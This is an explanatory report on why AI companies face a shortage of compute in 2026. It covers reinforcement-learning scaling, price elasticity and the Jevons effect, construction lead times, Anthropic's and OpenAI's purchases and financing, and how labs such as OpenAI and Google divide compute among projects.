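Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 90% of that gain at 9 times C_mid and 95% at 19 times, so the developer has to more than double its compute to go from 90% to 95%.

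The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curve, the old version would not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute. They also found that methods that look best on a small budget can do worse than others on a large one. Their extrapolations worked, but they relied on large tests. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate at 100,000, and their larger comparisons took up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, or 16% of the largest run. Reinforcement learning may therefore need much larger tests than the 1% tests in the imaginary lab.

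According to a more recent paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve usually flattens only at a late stage that most training never reaches. Before then, the scores also fit a simpler law well, with each doubling of compute adding about the same amount. Extrapolating with either law was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. A developer that sees the same gain from each doubling has little reason to stop, especially if it can raise the ceiling later with a larger model or a new set of tasks.

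Training and using models now both involve generating far more text. In their standard setup, Khatri and colleagues had the model make 16 attempts at each of 48 problems for every update. Each attempt could use up to 14,336 tokens, for a total of up to about 11 million tokens per update. Long reasoning also increases the compute needed for every answer customers receive, so a method that saves compute in pre-training can require more for inference.

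There is strong evidence that these methods have used a great deal of compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It is less clear whether other uses of this size will follow, though AI agents that propose and run experiments could be one.

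### When greater efficiency increases total use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine made it possible to do the same work with less coal. Whether compute follows the same pattern depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a developer cuts the compute per token and lowers the price in proportion, then

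new total compute ÷ old total compute = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

The Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency raises total compute use, requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. Suppose the compute needed per token halves and the price halves with it. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as many tokens and total compute falls by 29%. At an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as many and the total stays the same. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and the total rises by 41%.

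Demirer and colleagues have the most direct estimate of how demand responds to price. Several companies often sell access to the same model, at prices that change from day to day. When one of these companies changed its price, its sales responded with an elasticity just above 1. The response of the whole market is probably smaller, because some of the customers a price cut attracts were already buying the same model from another company. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely for the market as a whole. Their estimate is preliminary, and it doesn't capture companies that take a year to build a product around cheap tokens. It also relies on data from OpenRouter, which handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026).

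On July 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of the model, by about 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company credited more efficient systems, but also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI says that one set of software improvements lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and that another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Those two gains alone would not cover an 80% price cut, so competition may have contributed.

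OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the response to discounts on both models between July 27 and August 14. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, against 1.1-fold for Sol, the version that stayed at its list price. If the discounts were the same size as the announced cuts, spending on Luna nearly tripled. (They may not have been, since they began three days before the announcement.)

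A 20% discount on Terra is unlikely to have created more than five times as much work for AI to do, so these numbers probably overstate any Jevons effect. OpenRouter found that most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs. The models were also only a few weeks old, so their use would probably have grown anyway. The episode shows that OpenAI can fill the capacity of its own chips by cutting prices, but it is much weaker evidence about the total demand for compute.

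Longer trends don't settle whether lower prices lead to more spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But models also improved over that time and customers found new uses for them, which could have raised spending even if lower prices had little effect. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42, but that figure comes from a simulated market and so reflects the simulation's assumptions.

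Rising AI bills have pushed some companies to start curbing their use and looking for cheaper models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). The Jevons effect may well prove real over several years, but the evidence for it is weak so far. An elasticity of demand near 1 would be enough to explain why efficiency hasn't ended the shortage, because customers would use up all the compute it saved.

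### Buying because competitors buy

The value of compute also depends on how much competitors have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of two developers, one with ten times the compute of the other. If both adopt the same efficient method, both get better models, but the gap is still tenfold.

A simple game shows how this adds to demand. Two developers compete for a market worth 100 and divide it in proportion to their compute, which costs 1 per unit. Each can buy either 10 or 20 units. The table shows one developer's profit.

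| | Competitor has 10 | Competitor has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has 10 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Developer has 20 | 46.7 | 30 |

Whatever the competitor does, the developer makes more with 20 units. The same is true for the competitor, so both buy 20. Each still gets half of the market, but makes 30 instead of 40. If they could buy any amount, they would stop at 25 units each, because the next unit would bring in less than it cost. If chips cost half as much, they would stop at 50 units each, and each would spend the same amount as before and still have half of the market.

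The game leaves out what customers gain from better models and assumes that model quality doesn't affect the size of the market. Real developers also lose business quickly when they fall behind. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically led for only a few months. None of the top ten models of December 2025 had existed in February. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell at a good price, so developers need compute just to keep their existing customers.

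In theory, competition doesn't always increase demand for compute. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then compete on price. In this model, price competition reduces the profit from a more capable system, so a dominant developer has a stronger reason to expand its compute than either of two competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews older work on research races, including models in which a firm that falls too far behind gets discouraged. Competition probably adds most to demand when the leaders are close, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to be.

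There is little direct evidence of how much compute companies buy for this reason. Epoch's account of GPT-5 suggests that competitors affected how OpenAI used its chips, but not how many it bought. The rapid turnover of leading models fits the idea, but it could also happen simply because developers keep finding better methods.

### Is the demand unlimited?

None of these explanations gives a developer a reason to buy unlimited compute at a fixed price. Kaplan's power law flattens, a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the two developers in the game stop at 25 units. If demand looks endless, it is probably because the value of compute kept rising while companies bought more. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but the price of renting an H100 later rose. If demand had stayed fixed, that much extra supply should have lowered the price.

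Under the power law, when a developer has ten times as much compute, one more unit lowers the loss by only about an eleventh as much as before. The developer will pay the same price for that unit only if a given reduction in loss has become about eleven times as valuable. If compute grows fourfold, the reduction has to become about 4.3 times as valuable.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while its compute, measured at constant prices, grew roughly fourfold. If the value of a better model rises in proportion to revenue, an additional unit of compute was worth nearly three times as much to Anthropic as a year earlier. The company could therefore reasonably feel a greater shortage of compute even though it had about four times as much.

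But this can't go on for long. Two more years of twelvefold growth would take Anthropic's revenue to about $10 trillion a year. If revenue only tripled each year while compute kept quadrupling, the value of an extra unit of compute would fall by about 30% a year, and the company would soon have enough at the going price.

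## Why can rich companies not simply buy as much as they want?

A company that wants another gigawatt of compute can't get it next week at any price. Somebody has to make the chips, assemble them into servers, put up a building and connect it to as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes use. Each of those jobs takes months or years, so companies have to order long before they know how much compute they will need.

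### From the chip to the data centre

A chip starts in a fabrication plant, or fab. It then needs fast memory beside it, a server to house it and links to thousands of other chips. The servers need a building with cooling and a very large power connection. Epoch AI has estimated the lead time at each level of investment.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
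| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the time a project takes, though individual projects vary a lot. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch expected Meta's much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years.

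These estimates date from about mid-2025, when Epoch predicted that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of the largest developers' compute. Growth hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity in 2025, according to Mint, and its spending is on course to triple in 2026. Epoch had assumed that investors would wait to see the returns on one build-out before paying for the next. Instead, developers have been signing contracts for capacity that is years from delivery.

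The lead time for renting is also out of date. A start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator wanted 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Large orders take much longer. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*, Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs and expected them to provide over a gigawatt by the end of 2026. That is a wait of about 14 months, even though Google was already making the chips.

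For large buyers, power and finished buildings currently seem scarcer than chips. In April 2026, J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, blamed the shortage of compute on slow construction, long waits for hardware and a lack of electricity. He said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026 (The Decoder, *The AI industry is running out of compute*, 2026). S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers that manufacturers expect to ship. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, although Reuters couldn't verify this (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

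Chips are scarce too, but the Indian firms waiting for them expected to wait months rather than years. Memory is harder to judge because a shortage of it would show up as late servers, and Kardwell's complaint about hardware doesn't distinguish between memory and chip shortages. Which shortage is most severe could also change, because a new chip factory takes longer to build than a power plant.

### How much should a company order?

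Suppose a company has to order its capacity two years ahead, and each unit costs 1 and brings in 3 if customers need it. The company misses out on a profit of 2 for each unit it is short and loses 1 for each unit it doesn't need.

Let p be the probability that the company will need the next unit. Ordering that unit is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

2 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/3

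The company should therefore keep adding units until the chance of needing the next one falls to one in three. It will then run short in a third of cases, even though it made the best decision it could.

For example, say demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 400 units. The best order is 300, which yields an average profit of 400. An order of 400 would guarantee that the company never runs short, but it would reduce the average profit by an eighth, to 350.

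The one-in-three result depends on the made-up earnings of 3 per unit. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was a little over twice its total spending on compute. If a unit earned twice its cost, the company should expect to be short half of the time. Revenue was nearly seven times the cost of serving customers, and at that ratio the company should expect to be short about one-seventh of the time. Both ratios are averages, but the decision about how much to buy depends on what the last unit would earn.

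Companies can also correct a bad order later by buying or selling capacity. If a company can buy a missing unit at short notice for 1.5, being short costs it only 0.5 per unit. It should then order only enough in advance to cover demand in a third of cases, and plan to look for last-minute capacity in the rest. Being able to resell spare capacity justifies a larger advance order. If the company can sell a spare unit for 0.8, it loses only 0.2 on it and should order enough to cover demand in about nine cases out of ten.

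The formula treats one huge loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total, which is wrong for a company that could go bankrupt. Zach Bratun-Glennon, an investor at Gradient Ventures, told the Journal that a start-up could bankrupt itself by overbuying, or stunt its growth and anger its users by underbuying. Noah Shinn, who runs the AI assistant Instinct, has wondered whether to buy compute now for a future with 100 million users. If those users don't arrive, the purchase could bankrupt a company that has just raised $1 billion. Such a company should order less than the amount the formula gives, and will therefore run short more often.

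### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the risk

Mint reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this problem a "genuine dilemma" at the New York Times DealBook Summit in 2025. He said that some companies were "YOLO-ing" (betting recklessly) and had turned "the risk dial too far".

OpenAI replied in an April 2026 memo to some of its investors, obtained by Bloomberg, that Anthropic's caution looked in hindsight "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". OpenAI expected to have a low-double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 by 2030, and estimated that Anthropic would have seven or eight in 2027.

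OpenAI was right that Anthropic had underestimated demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April. Its service for software developers was down for about 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8. The Decoder reports that the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages.

The short-term capacity Anthropic bought later was also expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the $5 billion it spent on this capacity and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

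Amodei may still have ordered a reasonable amount given what he knew. Even a good order sometimes leaves a company short, and that may have happened in 2026. To judge his decision, we would have to know how likely such growth looked when Anthropic placed its orders. OpenAI may have forecast demand better, or it may have taken a bigger gamble that happened to succeed. OpenAI also had a reason to present its spending as foresight, since many critics had called its build-out too expensive and the memo was for the people paying for it.

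Anthropic has since ordered an enormous amount of compute. It told investors in a draft of its prospectus that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

### Rents and contracts in 2026

Renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip, one generation newer than the H100, cost $2.75 an hour in February 2026 and $4.08 in April, according to an index that The Decoder cites. CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips, had already raised prices by more than 20% in late 2025. It also began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. By October 2026, cloud companies often wanted as much as 30% of the cost upfront and sometimes asked start-ups to find a guarantor.

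Anthropic was looking for capacity that already existed. In late March, its co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at the offices of xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX. Two months later, SpaceX disclosed the resulting deal in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could cancel with 90 days' notice.

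The two companies have since expanded the lease. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion, and the lease can be cancelled after initial periods that end in early 2027, according to The Indian Express (2026). The monthly payment rises to $3.1 billion in December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). That comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all of its compute in the third quarter.

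It is unclear how long Anthropic will keep paying this. In November, its executives told analysts that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk says they told him they would very probably keep renting and wanted much more compute. Both sides are negotiating in public, so neither statement is very reliable.

Earlier in 2026, Amodei called Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to ask for capacity for Anthropic. Meta debated the request before declining for the time being, according to people familiar with the matter in the Journal story. Meta may have valued the chips more than any rent it could charge, or it may not have wanted to help a competitor. Anthropic also told investors that its regular suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus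 Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic pays for its build-out. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. By August 2026, Epoch had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, none of it borrowed by Anthropic itself. Lenders had committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

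About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages as the equipment arrives. It buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers part of the remaining loss on most of the debt.

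| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Group B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2. They are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Developers borrow to build them and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion for Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, which suggests they see a real risk of delay or default.

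Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. This is reasonable, but the study is about a single company whose revenue then grew fivefold in five months. Lenders also accepted Anthropic's own credit for only 13% of the chip debt. For the rest they relied on Broadcom, which could owe up to $29 billion, so the arrangement works only as long as lenders trust Broadcom to pay. A $63 billion deal in October could add about $43 billion to the amount Broadcom might owe, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

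Anthropic also has a lot of money of its own. According to its filing, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, out of $141.1 billion raised since it began. Anthropic expected to raise another $84.6 billion by selling shares to the public and to business partners, at the midpoint of the price range it set in November.

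In the November 10 version of the filing, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, and its cash and investments in June were almost twice that amount. It expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). After the first year, the payments would average about $117 billion a year.

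Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. To pay $117 billion a year and keep that share the same, the company would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic can easily pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

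Anthropic can cover certain lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to Broadcom. The interest is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Money could become Anthropic's tightest limit by 2028, though it isn't today.

Money already limits how much compute weaker companies can buy. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that lenders who lent 80% of a chip's value in the summer of 2026 wanted to lend only 50% to 60% by November. On those terms, a company that buys chips on credit has to find at least twice as much cash for each one. Waters also reports that OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn but had raised only about $15 billion by November 12. He is a market commentator who expects a crash, and he takes his figures from other reports.

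### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

The financial press published at least four totals for Anthropic's commitments within six weeks. This report takes Fortune's figure secondhand from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Reuters' total for six partners over a decade, from a confidential draft |
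| $542–567 billion | October | Fortune's total: $417 billion of agreements plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | October 26 | A press tally that includes conditional deals |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, through 2045 |

The totals mix firm obligations with maximum amounts. Reuters described its $518 billion figure as a minimum, but the six amounts in its report add up to that only if they include the maximum of $84.5 billion that Anthropic might have paid xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel. The obligations to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom came to $413.7 billion, or about 80% of the total, which is the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

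The commitments also grew while reporters were adding them up. Between the end of September and the end of October, the minimum for Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the maximum for SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. The source of the $807 billion figure is unclear, because the Indian Express credits it to the New York Times, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) credits it to MarketWatch.

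Anthropic's own figure is the best available, but it is also incomplete. The previous version of the filing, dated November 2, left out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because the contracts set no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

### The sceptics' case

Nearly everyone who talks about a shortage of compute benefits when others believe there is one. Nvidia and SpaceX can charge more if buyers expect to miss out. OpenAI used the shortage to defend its spending to investors, and Anthropic used it in a prospectus to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

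Announcements of new capacity are also unreliable. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Journal that "lots of things have been announced and then canceled", and that others turned out much smaller than planned. Some start-ups that expected a surge in demand have instead had to resell capacity they couldn't use, and SpaceX is looking for new customers for about 50,000 H200 chips that Anthropic may give up.

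On November 25, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its quotes for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. A month earlier, Musk had told investors that customers were hounding him for more compute. Waters argues that sellers don't cut the price of a product when buyers are competing for it.

The cancelled projects are poor evidence against a shortage, because cancelling a data centre reduces the future supply of compute. Spare capacity at some companies isn't strong evidence either. When thousands of companies guess their needs years ahead, some will order too much even if most order too little. Prices are a better test, because sellers who claim that compute is scarce can't charge more for it unless customers are willing to pay.

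Prices for most of 2026 support the claim of a shortage. Older chips should get cheaper as better ones arrive, yet the one-year rental price of an H100 rose 60% in a year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multi-year leases on chips of the H100's generation were paying up to twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. She has an interest in saying so, but independent figures also show prices rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour on November 28. That is more than double the April price of a Blackwell chip, although the two figures were calculated differently.

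The evidence for late November is mixed. In the same week, the price of the B200 rose 4.7% and the price of the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell 5.7%. Waters cites an index of actual trades in which the H100 fell 4.2% over a month, to $3.19 an hour. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research think the SpaceX cut brought prices for small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already pay, rather than signaling a collapse. Some of the surplus is also in the wrong place, because new American export restrictions have left parts of Asia with too much capacity.

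Musk says rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising, sometimes sharply, for large connected clusters. He sells both, so his word alone isn't enough. But his explanation fits what is known about lead times, since many buildings can hold a few hundred chips and very few can power 50,000 in one place. If he is right, the shortage could end for start-ups while frontier developers still couldn't get what they wanted.

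The sceptics are probably right that sellers exaggerate and that the market for small clusters had begun to ease by the end of November, but they haven't shown that large clusters are plentiful. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour, from early 2027, for the H200s that Anthropic may give up. If it has to accept much less, that would suggest the shortage is easing for large buyers too.

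## How do companies decide which projects get compute?

While a company waits for new data centres, it has to divide the compute it already has. Researchers usually don't pay for chips, so somebody else has to decide who gets them. The method matters because researchers learn which kinds of proposals succeed and write more of those.

### Four ways to divide a fleet

| Method | How it works | What it rewards |
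|---|---|---|
| Team budgets | Each team gets a fixed amount for a few months | Having a large budget already, and using all of it |
| Priority queue | Jobs wait in line, and urgent ones go first | Convincing others that a job is urgent |
| Internal price | Teams get credits and spend them on chips | Saving credits and designing cheap experiments |
| Executive decision | Managers rank the projects | Persuading managers, or working on what they already favour |

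Budgets let a team plan ahead, but they can leave compute with a team whose experiments are less valuable. The imaginary lab has 100 units and five experiments, which need 25 units each and are worth 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Suppose one team proposes the best three, another team proposes the other two, and each gets 50 units. The first team runs its best two experiments and the second team runs both of its own, for a total value of 120. Moving 25 units from the second team to the first would raise the total to 140.

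If the teams can trade, they will make that move themselves. The second team's worst experiment is worth 0.4 per unit and the first team's unfunded one is worth 1.2, so both gain at any price in between. Google Brain, a research lab that merged with DeepMind in 2023, had a market like this. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described it to Bloomberg in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Each Brain researcher received credits and used them to buy chips at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits or borrowed from teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

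Researchers can pool their credits to run a medium-sized experiment, but a very large one would need credits from hundreds of people who would rather use them on their own ideas. Company leaders therefore usually step in and give large training runs priority. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says that supply is tight whenever the company is training large models.

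OpenAI relies heavily on executive decisions. Every one to two months, chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, Chen said in a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Even ten minutes on each project would take 50 hours, so they must depend a good deal on what the teams tell them and on which ideas they already believe in. Chen says people also try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs. In 2024 the company also had a compute budget that it reassessed every quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

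The advantage of this system is that two people can back a large project that most of their colleagues doubt. Chen says that OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models was very unpopular, because pre-training and post-training were already working well and few people saw a need for anything else. (He didn't list the unpopular bets that failed.)

Ioannis Antonoglou thought Google DeepMind was giving too little compute to post-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier but weren't sure DeepMind would pursue it, so they left in 2024 to found a start-up, ReflectionAI. Chen and Antonoglou both turned out to be right about the method, which is partly why journalists interview them. Their stories also suggest that when a few executives control the compute, their beliefs can make a whole lab early or late to an idea.

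### Why free compute runs out

Researchers who don't pay for compute have a reason to request more as long as another experiment would teach them anything. The company should stop sooner, when the next experiment is worth less than the compute it uses. Requests will therefore exceed supply even if the company owns the right amount of compute.

Suppose that a lab's first unit of compute is worth 2, its 1,000th is worth nothing, and the value falls evenly in between:

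value of unit q = 2 − q ÷ 500

If the market price is 0.5, the lab should own 750 units. Its researchers will ask for 1,000, so it will have to refuse a quarter of what they want. If they think of twice as many ideas at every level of quality, the lab should own 1,500 units, but they will ask for 2,000, and it will still have to refuse a quarter. A manager who kept buying until every request was met would waste money. In the first case, the last 250 units would cost 125 and produce only 62.5 of value.

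Requests for compute can also grow without new ideas, because a researcher can test 100 settings of an experiment instead of 10, or repeat it on a larger model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute has been scarce at the company for many years and that the most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate it. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the pain of these decisions "goes up, not down, over time". Yet OpenAI's electrical capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Perhaps the experiments it refuses are getting more valuable, or perhaps its staff are asking for more compute because they get it for free. Brockman's descriptions fit both explanations. He also said that almost any mathematically sound idea now gives pretty good results, which would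 make the list of requests very long even if many of them weren't worth the compute.

The length of the queue for compute can overstate or understate how much researchers need. If managers usually grant half of what people request, a sensible researcher asks for twice what she needs. But researchers also drop some good ideas without ever requesting compute. In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor competing models could identify the leader. He discussed the problem with colleagues, quickly concluded that he couldn't get enough compute at Google to work on it, and left to found Elorian, a start-up that specialises in visual reasoning. If other researchers dropped ideas for the same reason but stayed at Google, nobody would have a record of those ideas.

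An internal price is more informative than a queue because researchers have to give something up to get compute. But a high price in credits doesn't show that the company should buy more chips. If Google had doubled everybody's credits at Brain, the price would have roughly doubled with the same chips and ideas. A better test is whether the best project a company refuses is worth more than it would cost to rent the compute. Chen and Pachocki should be able to tell from their ranking which project that is, although they would still have to put a value on it. Chen said that the hardest calls are about projects "we just can't fund right now", but he didn't say what any of them were worth.

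### Customers or research

Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Downing, but the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. A shared pool allows experiments to run when customers are less active. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily offered customers double usage at off-peak times, The Decoder reports, so it evidently had some spare capacity then. But at peak times, an experiment uses chips that could be serving a customer.

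The two uses are hard to compare because customers pay now and research earns money later, if at all. Suppose a group of chips could earn a profit of 3 from customers this year, or run a research project with a 40% chance of earning 10 in two years. The expected profit from the research is 4. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, that is worth about 3.3 today, so the company should run the research. At 20% a year it is worth about 2.8, and the company should serve the customers. A company that is short of cash should use the higher rate, so it will do less long-term research than a richer company with the same chips and ideas.

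In practice nobody knows the chance is 40%, whereas revenue from customers is easy to measure. This probably biases decisions towards customers. But keeping customers is also an investment, since one who leaves because of outages may not come back.

Some Google researchers feel they are losing compute to paying customers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google's search and cloud businesses compete for the same TPUs. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work nearly doubled in one quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion, so Google has promised outsiders a great deal of capacity. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its leaders make sure DeepMind has the resources to build frontier models. That protects work on Gemini, but may not protect research that has little to do with it.

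OpenAI has described the same conflict. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch new features and invest in research. Demand from software developers also grew, from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026.

However, companies sometimes put their own research ahead of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its growth had hurt reliability and performance for free users and several groups of subscribers, especially at peak hours. It still devoted most of its compute to research and internal use in the first half of that year.

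Companies also ration compute among their customers, but they can use prices to do it. In early April, OpenAI stopped charging businesses by the message for Codex, its coding tool, and began charging by the token. A customer who pays by the token has to consider whether a long job is worth the money. The company's own researchers mostly don't have to, so their requests are a poorer guide to what compute is worth.

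### The dispute at Google

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, helped lead Gemini's development. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, he left for OpenAI. The story doesn't identify the other project or give the size of the cut, so outsiders can't judge whether Google made a mistake.

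It isn't clear that the cut was why Shazeer left, either. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* quotes his farewell post from June, which praises his colleagues and doesn't mention compute. That is weak evidence, since few people complain in a farewell post. But Shazeer had also left Google in 2021, after the company decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years. The loss of compute may have been one reason among several.

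Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the Journal also reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to move compute to projects he considers important, and that Demis Hassabis was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research. Hassabis was running DeepMind for most of this period, so if the claim about him is true, even the head of the lab didn't fully control how its compute was used.

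Brin's interventions could be good for research, because a founder can rescue an unusual project that a committee would reject and doesn't have to worry about his next promotion. But each rescue takes compute away from somebody who was counting on it. Dai says researchers at Google couldn't always rely on getting the compute they had been promised. In 2024, the company paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. If researchers can lose their compute halfway through a project, they have a reason to choose projects they can finish quickly.

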